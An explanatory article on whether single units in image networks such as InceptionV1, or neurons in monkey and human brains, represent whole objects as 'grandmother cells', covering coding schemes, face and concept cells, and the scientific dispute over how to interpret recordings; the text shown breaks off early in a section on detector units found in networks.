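# Grandmother cells and object-detector units: does a neural network represent an object in a single unit?

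## What would it mean for one unit to represent an object?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one particular person, object or category in all its appearances, and to nothing else. Such a cell would fire when its owner saw their grandmother from the front, from behind or in an old photograph, but not when they saw anyone else. The name dates from about 1969 and began as a joke among neuroscientists. Artificial neural networks revived interest in the idea, because researchers can record how every unit in a network responds to every picture. The best-known candidate is a unit in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described it as a detector of dog heads in any pose.

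### Units, layers and receptive fields

The elements are units (much of the literature says neurons), and each outputs a single number, its activation. A unit takes in the activations of units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The usual function in image networks is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which turns every negative sum into zero:

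a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1.5 on a snout input, 0.5 on a fur input and −2 on a wheel input, and a bias of −1. A picture that yields 2 for snout, 1 for fur and 0 for wheels gives 3 + 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 2.5. If the picture also has a wheel of strength 2, the sum drops to −1.5, so the unit outputs zero. In a real network, the weights are not set by hand but adjusted a little at a time during training to reduce the network's errors, so researchers have to find out what a unit responds to.

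A network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and the network computes a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, researchers usually treat a whole channel as one unit and take its activation to be the value at one position or the highest value on the grid. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, which has a middle layer of 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid. That layer produces 100,352 numbers per photograph, but treating each channel as one unit leaves only 512 units to interpret.

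The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple chain of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Each layer therefore widens the field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. With the dimensions that Szegedy and colleagues published, and along the path with the widest filters, a first-layer unit of InceptionV1 has a field 7 pixels wide. The field is 59 pixels wide after the first of the network's nine main modules and 235 after the fourth, which is wider than the 224-pixel input. A unit near the input therefore cannot respond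 to the whole of a dog's head that fills the picture, whatever its weights, because its field covers only a small part of the head, such as a bit of an ear. Even in a wide field, the pixels near the centre count for more because more paths lead from them to the unit.

### ImageNet, and why its networks learn so much about dogs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, over 14 million of them by 2014. Most research uses the smaller set from its yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one contained a given object.

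Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are breeds of dog. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, so there are between about 88,000 and 156,000 training images of dogs. InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which has 22 layers of weights, won the 2014 competition. An ensemble of seven such networks left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 6.67% of images; a single network, run once on each image, did so for 10.07%. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, two classes that most people could not tell apart.

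Training on such a task favours anything that helps to classify dogs. A network can first separate dogs from the other 880 classes and then compare ears, snouts and coats, and the correct label stays the same whichever way the head is turned. Olah and colleagues find it unsurprising that many units end up with dog-related functions. The organisers chose the classes so that none contains another, so there is no "dog" class. If a unit detected dog heads in general, the network would have learned that category without a label for it.

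Because the collection contains so many dogs, a unit that responds to anything furry will have plenty of them among the images that activate it most strongly, and a researcher could mistake it for a dog detector.

### Selectivity and invariance

The question "Does this unit represent dog heads?" conflates two properties, selectivity and invariance. Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to its category and not to other things. Invariance is how consistent its response stays when its preferred object changes in pose, size, position or lighting.

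A unit can be invariant without being selective, and vice versa. A unit that responds to the texture of fur would be highly invariant for dogs, firing whether the dog faces left, faces right or lies on its back, but it would fire just as readily for a bear or a fur hat. A unit that responds to dog heads facing left would not fire for bears or hats, but it would also stop firing when the dog looks the other way. Olah and colleagues found separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1, which feed later units that respond to both. They also warn that a fur detector and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated across photographs even though they are importantly different.

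*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) proposes a score for a unit's invariance. Each unit gets a threshold set so that it "fires" for about 1% of random inputs. The inputs that activate the unit most are then transformed slightly, by rotation for example. The score is the fraction of these transformed inputs that make the unit fire, divided by the fraction of random inputs that do. A unit that fires for 60% of the transformed inputs scores 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. A unit that is always on scores only 1 / 1 = 1, so a unit can't score well just by responding to everything. Firing for only 1% of inputs is a kind of selectivity, but the score doesn't depend on whether those inputs are dogs or hats, so the fur unit can still score well.

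The architecture itself provides some invariance to position. A channel applies the same filter at every position, and pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, discard some information about exact position. The architecture has no comparable mechanism for handling a head that turns in depth. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to build such complicated invariances into a fixed architecture, so a network has to learn them.

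In practice the two properties may conflict. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, a study of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, found that the cells most selective for shape were also more selective for size and position. A grandmother cell would need to be highly selective for one object but respond to it at any size or position.

The images that activate a unit most strongly also don't show which changes to an image would leave its activation nearly the same. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, therefore searched for images that differed as much as possible from a unit's best one while keeping the unit's activation nearly unchanged. The results depended heavily on how they measured difference. Maximising the difference in raw pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising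 it in the network's middle layers changed texture and maximising it in the late layers changed pose.

### Three ways to code eight objects

So far the question has concerned one unit at a time, but it looks different for a whole layer. Suppose a layer has to distinguish eight objects, and each unit is either on or off.

| Object | Eight dedicated units | Two active units among five (A to E) | Three on/off units |
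|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10000000 | A, B | 001 |
| cat | 01000000 | A, C | 010 |
| car | 00100000 | A, D | 011 |
| cup | 00010000 | A, E | 100 |
| lamp | 00001000 | B, C | 101 |
| bus | 00000100 | B, D | 110 |
| fish | 00000010 | B, E | 111 |
| tree | 00000001 | C, D | 000 |

The dedicated units form a localist code, the pairs a sparse code, and the three on/off units a distributed code. The pairs are sparse only in a loose sense, because a strictly sparse code has only a small proportion of its units active at a time, and here two in five are active. With a hundred units, the same scheme would have 2% active and could represent 4,950 objects. Whether a code is localist depends on how many things each unit responds to. The number of units that respond to each thing doesn't matter, as *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* explains, so a network with five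 identical dog units still has a localist code for dogs.

The obvious weakness of dedicated units is their limited capacity. Twenty units can represent only 20 objects if each unit is dedicated to one object. The same twenty can represent 190 objects if each object is assigned a different pair of units, and 1,048,576 if each is assigned a different on/off pattern across all twenty.

Losing a unit affects each code differently. Destroying one dedicated unit removes one object and leaves the other seven untouched. Destroying unit A in the sparse code removes half the pattern for four objects, but all eight remain distinguishable if we know A is lost (B alone can only mean dog). Destroying one of the three on/off units collapses the eight objects into four indistinguishable pairs. Distributed codes have the resilience they are known for only when they use more units than the minimum needed to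 distinguish the objects. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, make a similar point about networks in which a random 20% of units fail at any moment. A fully distributed pattern always loses a fifth of its information. A single dedicated unit has a 20% chance of being lost and is otherwise unharmed, and with two independent copies the chance of losing both is 4%.

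A later layer needs only one connection to a dedicated unit to detect whether a dog is present. With the other codes it has to combine several units, which a network can easily do with a weighted sum. If the three on/off units are x, y and z, the sum −x − y + z equals 1 for the dog and is zero or less for the other seven objects. Such a weighted combination of the units in a layer is a direction, and a single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. A layer can therefore have a direction for dogs without having a dog unit.

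The compact codes fail when two objects appear together. Activating the patterns for dog (001) and cat (010) at the same time produces 011, the code for car. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which small networks developed dedicated units when they had to hold a series of words in memory, but not when they were given words one at a time. An image classifier has to name only one object per picture, so dedicated units may be less necessary for it.

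### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that a unit "represents" dogs may mean any of three things.

The information claim is that knowing the unit's activation changes the odds that the picture shows a given category, such as dogs. This claim is easy to satisfy. Dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet's classes, so if 40% of the pictures that strongly activate a fur unit show dogs, the unit carries information about dogs even though most of those pictures show something else.

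To call a unit a detector is to claim that it reliably indicates a category. How reliable it must be depends partly on how we define "detector", as Gale and colleagues concede. They propose a reasonable minimum, which is that there should be some threshold of activation that most pictures of the category exceed, and above which pictures of the category outnumber all others. The fur unit, at 40%, fails the second condition. A left-facing head unit might qualify as a detector of left-facing heads but not of dog heads, because it misses too many dog heads.

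The grandmother-cell claim is that one unit alone represents a category and represents nothing else. A strict test of the second part requires the unit's lowest activation for any member of the category to be higher than its highest activation for any non-member. A dog unit would fail if even one dog image activated it less than one cat image did. Gale, Martin and Bowers could run this test exhaustively in 2018 because they created a small data set and could present every pattern in it. Nobody can present every possible photograph, so for an image network the claim is easier to refute than to establish.

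Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, defines a localist unit as one that has meaning on a stand-alone basis, without reference to its neighbours. This definition allows several units to each represent the same object. It also leaves open whether later layers use the unit, which we can't determine just by recording its responses.

### Why the output units do not settle it

In image classifiers of this sort, each output unit stands for a category by design. InceptionV1 has 1,000 output units, one per class. During training, the target for a husky photograph is 1 for the husky unit and 0 for the other 999, a scheme known as one-hot coding. Tausani and colleagues can refer to a "cup" neuron in the output layer of a similar network without investigating what it responds to, because the designers assigned it that category in advance.

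But an output unit computes a weighted sum over the last hidden layer, which in InceptionV1 has 1,024 channels, so it measures activity along a direction in that layer. The sum −x − y + z did the same for the three on/off units, and an equally simple sum would work for the pairs or the dedicated units. A network could therefore have a dog unit at the output whichever of the three codes its last hidden layer used.

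The evidence suggests that hidden units differ from output units. Gale and colleagues worked with AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and used a second network to generate a hundred images that strongly activate a given unit. They then asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least four in five volunteers said yes for 59% of output units, compared with 4% and 3% of units in the two hidden layers tested.

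One-hot outputs may discourage dedicated units in earlier layers. When Gale and colleagues trained small networks in 2018 with outputs in a distributed code, typically up to a tenth of the hidden units passed the strict test. With one-hot outputs, very few did. They suggest that a network benefits from a few local codes but stops forming them in its hidden units once the output layer supplies them. On this view, the last hidden layer of a deep classifier is unlikely to contain local codes, and the middle and higher layers before it are more likely to. But the networks they tested had a single hidden layer and learned ten classes of artificial patterns, so the result may not hold for deep networks that classify photographs.

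## Where did the grandmother-cell idea come from, and do brains contain such cells?

Neuroscientists speculated about cells for whole objects before anyone called them grandmother cells, a precedent for expecting dedicated units in a network's higher layers. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces the name to a story the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT. In the story, a fictional neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed, seen from before or behind". He destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but no longer remembers his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross's abstract dates the story to 1967 and his text to about 1969. The later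 date is more likely because the novel came out in 1969.

Lettvin did not know that Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already made much the same proposal in earnest, in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967). Konorski called the cells gnostic units, after the Greek word for knowledge, and predicted them for faces, hands, animals, places and emotional expressions. He was extrapolating from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that cells at successive stages of the visual cortex respond to more specific patterns over a wider range of positions. If the sequence continued, the last cells would respond to whole objects.

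Konorski also knew that monkeys with damage to the inferotemporal cortex had trouble telling things apart by sight, and that some people with brain damage stop recognising one class of things, such as faces. He concluded that similar gnostic units are grouped in "gnostic fields", and Gross finds his map of these fields remarkably close to modern ones. But the injuries are better evidence for the fields than for the units, because losing a patch of face-processing cortex would ruin face recognition whether each cell represented one person or the cells represented each person jointly.

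Horace Barlow criticised the grandmother-cell idea, although his article *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) is often mentioned alongside it. He thought that a single cell could not represent all the dimensions of what we see, and proposed that a small number of "cardinal cells" do it together, an early version of a sparse code. The name plays on William James's "pontifical cell" of 1890, a single cell to which consciousness would be attached, since there are more cardinals than popes. Charles Sherrington had rejected the pontifical cell in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy", an early version of a distributed code.

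### Objections and replies

The most common objection to grandmother cells is that dedicated units have limited capacity. Collins and Jin point out in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a hundred on/off neurons can form about 10³⁰ patterns, far more than there are neurons in any brain, so no brain could have a separate cell for every possible sight.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, the best-known defender of grandmother cells, replies that the hypothesis has only ever covered familiar things, such as people, objects and words that someone has learned to identify. He makes this argument in a blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) assume that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 discrete objects. They also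 assume that the medial temporal lobes, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, contain about a billion neurons. That would leave more than 30,000 neurons for each object.

Brain cells also die, yet people don't suddenly lose the ability to recognise one particular person. Having many cells for each person would explain this, and the idea included such redundancy from the beginning. The surgeon in Lettvin's story had to destroy thousands of cells to remove a patient's concept of his mother. If the cells for one person are scattered among those for other people, even an injury would hardly ever destroy all of that person's cells and spare the rest.

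New objects are harder for a grandmother-cell theory to explain. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, give the examples of a tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table and a piece of toast that Bowers ate one February morning. Bowers met that piece of toast only once, so he must have recognised it through his experience of other toast. A cell for toast in general could explain this, but there are many kinds of bread and many ways to toast and butter it. However finely cells divide these categories, some distinction that matters in some context will have no cell of its own. If instead every piece of toast gets its own cell, and all these cells help to recognise the next piece, then the knowledge is spread over many cells and the code is no longer localist.

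Bowers answered that a person needs a cell for a specific tulip only if they can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise, he argued, a general tulip cell identifies the flower, and other cells active at all the lower levels represent its particular look. This reply seems fair, but it concedes that a distributed code represents anything new. The remaining dispute is whether the brain also has dedicated cells.

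Collins and Jin accept that division of labour and illustrate it with a simple model that Baum, Moody and Wilczek proposed in 1988. The input is a distributed code of 1,000 neurons, and each pattern activates 50 of them. When the network learns a person, it gives an unused memory cell equal connections from the 50 neurons active at that moment. The same person's full pattern later sends the cell an input of 50. An unrelated pattern activates only about 5% of those 50 neurons, so it sends about 2.5. With a threshold of 10, say, the cell doesn't respond to unrelated patterns but still fires when only a quarter of the person's features are visible, which gives an input of 12.5. Each new memory uses a new cell and hardly disturbs the old ones. Nothing in the design is biologically outlandish, so the theoretical objections don't rule out grandmother cells, and researchers have to look for them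 in the brain.

### Face cells in macaques

Gross was among the first to record neurons resembling Konorski's units. Around 1970, he and his colleagues at MIT found neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and to faces, and Konorski took them as confirmation of his idea. Other laboratories later found many more face cells. Almost nobody found cells selective for fruit or tree branches without training, although training could produce cells highly selective for arbitrary objects.

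Gross doubts that most face cells are grandmother cells. Even the most selective ones usually fire for a variety of individuals, though more weakly, and different cells respond to different aspects of a face. He suggests that face cells look so specialised because monkeys have to tell apart many faces that share the same general layout. A monkey that had to distinguish individual bananas would probably also have banana cells, whose responses varied with each banana's characteristics. A typical face cell is a detector for the category of faces, in the sense of the previous section.

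Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, studied how such cells respond to heads at different orientations. They located six face-selective patches in each of two monkeys with brain imaging, then recorded from single cells in four of the patches, two in the middle of the temporal lobe (ML and MF) and two further forward (AL and AM). Their main picture set showed 25 people at eight head orientations, which were full and half profile to each side, straight ahead, up, down and from behind.

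| Patch | Response to head orientation | Cells whose firing depended on who was shown | Average delay before cells responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF | specific to certain views | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL | the same for mirror-image views | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM | nearly the same for all views except the back of the head | 73% | 124 ms |

The mirror symmetry in AL surprised Freiwald and Tsao. Of 215 cells there, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to a frontal face. These cells responded almost equally to left and right profiles, with the weaker response averaging 92% of the stronger one. Tolerance for small rotations would explain responses to neighbouring views, but the two profiles are 180° apart. When they tested 57 AL cells with computer-rendered heads across the whole range of orientations, 43 had two separate response peaks at mirror-image orientations.

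In AM, the patch furthest forward, the pattern of firing across the cells depended more on the person than on the view. The response to one person in left profile was more like the response to the same person looking up than the response to someone else in left profile. Freiwald and Tsao explain the sequence with a three-stage model. Cells in the first stage respond to one person from one view. Each cell in the second pools the two profiles of a person, the two half profiles, or the frontal, upward and downward views, and each cell in the third pools all of these views. AM responded later than AL, which fits this order, since a direct route from the middle patches to AM would have activated both at about the same time.

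Their experiment also shows that a limited set of pictures can mislead. They first tested the cells with frontal faces, bodies, fruit and gadgets, and found that 86% of the cells in AL were face-selective, compared with 97% in the middle patches. But many of the AL cells that had not seemed face-selective responded most strongly to faces in profile, which the first set did not contain.

Some AM cells come close to the grandmother-cell description. Two of the published examples each responded strongly to only two of the 25 people, from almost every angle except behind. But the monkeys had never met any of these people, so no cell could have been set aside for them in advance. A cell can therefore look highly specific to one or two people when it is responding to a combination of features those people share. Cells that responded to many of the faces also carried information about who was shown,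 whatever the view.

### Concept cells in people

Recordings from single neurons in people come from epilepsy wards. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients, and surgeons may implant electrodes for several days to find where the seizures start. Fine wires, 40 micrometres thick, protrude from the tips of these electrodes and pick up the electrical pulses (spikes) of nearby neurons (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*). One wire usually picks up several neurons at once, so a program has to sort the spikes by shape. In one 16-minute recording, a cell that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal produced only 1% of the 17,439 spikes on its wire. Its response was invisible until the spikes had been sorted, so earlier researchers could easily have missed cells like this.

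Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. In a morning session they showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects and noted which of them made any cell fire. Later they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, along with others, six times each for one second. They counted a response only if the firing exceeded the cell's resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

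The 21 later sessions yielded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the sorting could not separate. Of the 993 signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average.

The most famous cell, in one patient's left hippocampus, fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes in a third of a second when her picture appeared and was almost silent otherwise. Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well each cell's firing separated pictures of one person or thing from all the rest. The score is about 0.5 if the firing is unrelated to that person or thing, and 1 if every picture of it evokes more firing than every other picture. The Aniston cell scored 1. They called a cell invariant if it scored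 higher for its person or thing than for any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 cells passed this test, 38 of them for a person.

That perfect score depends on how the researchers sorted the pictures. They counted photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt among the "other" pictures, and the cell did not respond to those photographs. A grandmother cell in the strict sense would have responded to Aniston no matter who else was in the picture.

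A cell in another patient responded to the actress Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and in costume as Catwoman, but not to someone else in the Catwoman costume. It also responded to the words "Halle Berry" on a screen. A face and a row of letters have no visual features in common, so the stimuli were linked by their meaning. Eight of the 132 responded to a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name. A later study also found responses to names spoken by a synthetic voice. Some of the best evidence came from a patient who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. One recording from this patient showed responses to both buildings.

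Researchers now call these neurons concept cells. They are easiest to find using subjects the patient cares about, so experimenters choose pictures to suit each patient. Rey and colleagues report a cell in a patient in London that responded to the cricketer Alastair Cook two months after a series in which he had starred.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues avoided claiming that any of the neurons coded for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant neurons responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. A session lasted about half an hour, so they could test only a tiny portion of the things a patient knows. If a cell responded to only one thing, a set of a hundred pictures would be very unlikely to include it, so each cell probably responds to other things too.

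Concept cells are found in the medial temporal lobes. Patients who lose parts of these lobes on both sides have trouble forming memories but can generally still perceive pictures normally. Concept cells are therefore unlikely to recognise faces themselves. They probably receive the result of that recognition and link it to other things the viewer knows.

### How many things does one cell respond to?

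Waydo and colleagues used the argument from coincidence to make an estimate. They used a larger set of recordings from the same research programme, with 1,425 signals from 34 sessions in 11 patients. An average session had 42 signals and 88 pictures.

Suppose a person knows 10,000 objects and each cell responds to exactly one of them. The chance that a given cell responds to one of 88 pictured objects is then 0.88%, so experimenters recording from 42 cells per session should find an average of 0.37 responsive cells. They found 7.9. If a person knows 30,000 objects, the expected number falls to 0.12.

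The same reasoning applies to the number of cells per object. If only one neuron in a billion responded to Jennifer Aniston, the chance of having it among the 42 recorded would be about one in 24 million. Since researchers did find such a cell, there must be a great many of them.

The quantity that Waydo and colleagues estimate is the sparseness, a, which is the fraction of all the things a person knows to which a neuron responds. For a grandmother cell, a is one divided by the number of known things. For a fully distributed code it is about one half. Before seeing any data, they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to r out of n pictures, Bayes' rule gives this probability density for a:

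p(a) = (n + 1) · C(n, r) · aʳ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʳ

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures out of n. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the curve peaks at 1% but is wide. If the pictures included the one object that a true grandmother cell responds to, that cell would produce the same curve as a cell that responds to 1% of everything. One cell's record isn't enough to distinguish the two, so Waydo and colleagues combined all the cells in each session, including those that never responded, and averaged the curves over the 34 sessions.

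With the strict criterion of five standard deviations, the averaged curve peaks at 0.23% and has a mean of 0.54%. With a looser criterion of three, it peaks at 0.70% and has a mean of 1.2%. They conclude that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, a neuron would respond to between about 50 and 150 of the things a person knows, and a typical picture would activate around five million of the billion neurons. Even at 0.23%, it would activate more than two million. The code is therefore very sparse, but each neuron still responds to far more than one thing.

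The model predicts the number of pictures that evoke a response better than it predicts the number of neurons that respond. If the sparseness a is 0.54%, the chance that a neuron responds to none of the 88 pictures is 0.9946⁸⁸, or 62%, so about 16 of the 42 neurons (38%) should respond to at least one. The actual average was 7.9. The number of pictures that evoked a response was 16.4, much closer to the predicted 17.9. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good, but the twofold error in the number of responsive neurons casts some doubt on the model's assumption that all neurons have the same sparseness. It seems more likely that some neurons respond to many things and others to almost nothing.

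Collins and Jin based their defence of grandmother cells on that possibility. They fitted the 2005 data with two populations of cells instead of one. In their analysis, fewer than 5% of the detected cells belong to a distributed code, and the rest respond so rarely that they could be grandmother cells. They add that electrodes miss most nearby neurons because these stay silent throughout a session, and that silent cells may outnumber the reported ones 30 to 1. If the silent cells are taken into account, the rarely responding cells could code for 100,000 categories or more.

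In the average session, 7.9 of 42 recorded cells responded. If each cell represented only one thing, about a fifth of the recorded cells would have been dedicated to the 88 pictures that the experimenters happened to choose, which is hard to believe. If there were 30 silent cells for each recorded one, the share would fall to well under 1%, which is easier to believe, especially as the experimenters chose pictures that the patients knew well. Waydo and colleagues accept both points and therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on a. They also raise the possibility that these neurons track which things are recent or familiar, in which case each might respond to one or a few of the several hundred things that are recent or familiar at the time. So the estimate refutes the idea that all the recorded cells are grandmother cells, but it can't exclude that some of them are, or that such cells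 are common among those that never fired.

### The dispute over what the recordings mean

In 2009, Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that recordings of this kind fit localist models better than the distributed models popular in psychology. In his version of the hypothesis, a grandmother cell codes for one thing but may respond more weakly to similar things. It identifies the thing it codes for only when its firing passes a threshold.

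Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They think he must mean where a network stores its knowledge, which is in the connections between cells, and they illustrate this with a well-known model of reading that has one unit per word. Showing the model "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", so a recording would find each unit responding to several words. But if the unit for "time" is deleted, the model no longer treats "time" as a word. The model's knowledge of a word is therefore local, even though its activity is spread across several units. If this is what Bowers means, recording what cells respond to can't confirm or rule out grandmother cells, and researchers would have to remove cells and see what is lost. They can do this in an artificial network, but not cell by cell in a human brain.

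The two sides also disagree about what Waydo and colleagues had shown. Plaut and McClelland report Bowers as suggesting that the 50 to 150 stimuli for each neuron might all be pictures of the same person. They reply that a was defined over distinct things, so a neuron that responded to only one thing would have an a of one divided by the number of things the person being recorded knows. If a is at least 0.2%, that person would know no more than 500 things. Their arithmetic is right, and Bowers's reading is wrong on this point.

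Quian Quiroga and Kreiman also replied to Bowers, in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). Two years earlier, Quian Quiroga and his collaborators had described the code as sparse but not a grandmother-cell code. The 2010 paper separates two versions of the hypothesis. The first, that only one neuron codes for a thing, is almost certainly false, because nobody would ever find that neuron. The second, that many neurons each code for only one thing, is possible but nearly untestable, because nobody can show a patient everything. In practice, longer testing often shows that a neuron responds to a second subject, usually one related to the first. The next day, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*.

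One can nearly always find a description that covers everything a cell responded to, so a description found afterwards explains very little. This weakens the defence that these neurons still code for one thing each, such as the Jedi. That defence would be stronger if someone used the description to predict the cell's response to a third Jedi and then tested the prediction.

People also disagree about whether a grandmother cell can represent a category. Bowers writes of "familiar categories" such as one's grandmother, but a commenter on his post objected that a grandmother is one person, and that a cell for any class of things, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell. By that standard, a dog-head unit would qualify only if it responded to a single dog. The question is worth asking about image classifiers only under the looser usage, which includes categories.

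In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao published a study of face cells in monkeys. In their data, each cell responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and the pattern over about 200 cells identified the face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers replied that the monkeys had been shown unfamiliar human faces, for which no theory predicts dedicated cells. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same complaint about the wider literature in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. Bowers also cites simulations in which artificial networks learned highly selective units.

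Bowers is right that an experiment with strangers can't show how a monkey's brain represents its companions. But his argument also weakens some of the evidence for his own view. The AM cells that Freiwald and Tsao recorded were highly selective among strangers, so selectivity alone is no sign that a cell is dedicated to one individual. Plaut and McClelland make a related complaint about an older study, in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The study didn't vary that face systematically, so it couldn't establish whether the cell responded to the person or to a distinctive feature that other faces might share. It also left the role of the other 849 cells unexplained.

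Collins and Jin show that a neuron can look like a grandmother cell because it was tested on too few people. They describe a network by John Hopfield that stores people in a fully distributed way, with each neuron active for 5% of them. If the network is shown 20 people, the average neuron responds to one, so many neurons look exactly like grandmother cells. To tell that they are not, one has to know how many people the network can store and extrapolate from the fraction that each neuron responds to.

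Asim Roy, whose definition of a localist unit appeared in the previous section, goes further than Bowers. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, claims that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. The historian and philosopher of science Ann-Sophie Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, considers them a failed idea, though an instructive one. Her objection is that nobody defined the idea precisely, not that an experiment refuted it. For example, it was unclear whether the cell would respond only to sight or also to the smell of a grandmother's house, and whether it would respond to one's own grandmother or to any. She argues that the metaphor's appeal obscured differences between possible mechanisms and drew attention away from alternatives such as sparse coding.

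In a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, Roy (2020) replies that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing. Both are selective, respond across several senses and have a meaning that a researcher can state, so any argument against one applies to the other. He adds that a cell whose firing has a meaning by itself can't belong to a population code, because only the whole pattern has meaning in such a code.

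The first half of this argument is somewhat persuasive. Gross did describe the original grandmother cell as responding across the senses, as concept cells do, so Barwich can't easily separate the two on that ground. The second half doesn't follow. We can learn something from a single cell that fires for both Aniston and Kudrow, but we still need another cell to know which of them is on the screen. Roy also quotes an estimate that 40% of medial temporal cells are abstract in this way. But in the 2005 recordings, invariant cells made up 39% of the cells that responded to anything and only 5% of all the cells recorded.

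### More recent recordings

Later studies have recorded more cells and paid more attention to their combined activity. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in the medial temporal lobes of 25 patients, who looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. They trained a program to identify a picture's category from the pattern of firing across the cells, and it also worked on pictures that were not used in training. The cells as a group must therefore respond in similar ways to things with similar meanings. A set of unrelated grandmother cells would not produce this result, because a cell that responds to only one object provides no information about the category of another.

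*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports a compatible result from 721 neurons in 24 patients who had to remember pictures from five categories. Information about the category was spread across a large share of the recorded neurons, and each neuron contributed only at certain moments. Because categories are broad, neither result rules out cells that respond to a single individual.

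In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that concept cells mostly carry no information about sensory detail, such as which picture of a person the patient saw. They argue that a full memory combines the activity of these cells with activity in the neocortex, which supplies the detail.

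## Which object-detecting units have been reported in image networks?

Since 2012, researchers have reported units in image networks that detect faces, cats, lamps, dogs and aeroplanes. Many of these units work as rough detectors, but very few come close to being grandmother cells. The number of detectors found depends a lot on how strictly a study matches units to words.

### Faces and cats in unlabelled video

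Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn something like a "grandmother neuron" from unlabelled images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. It had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Units at different positions had separate weights, unlike those in a convolutional channel, so the network had to learn most of its tolerance for changes in position.

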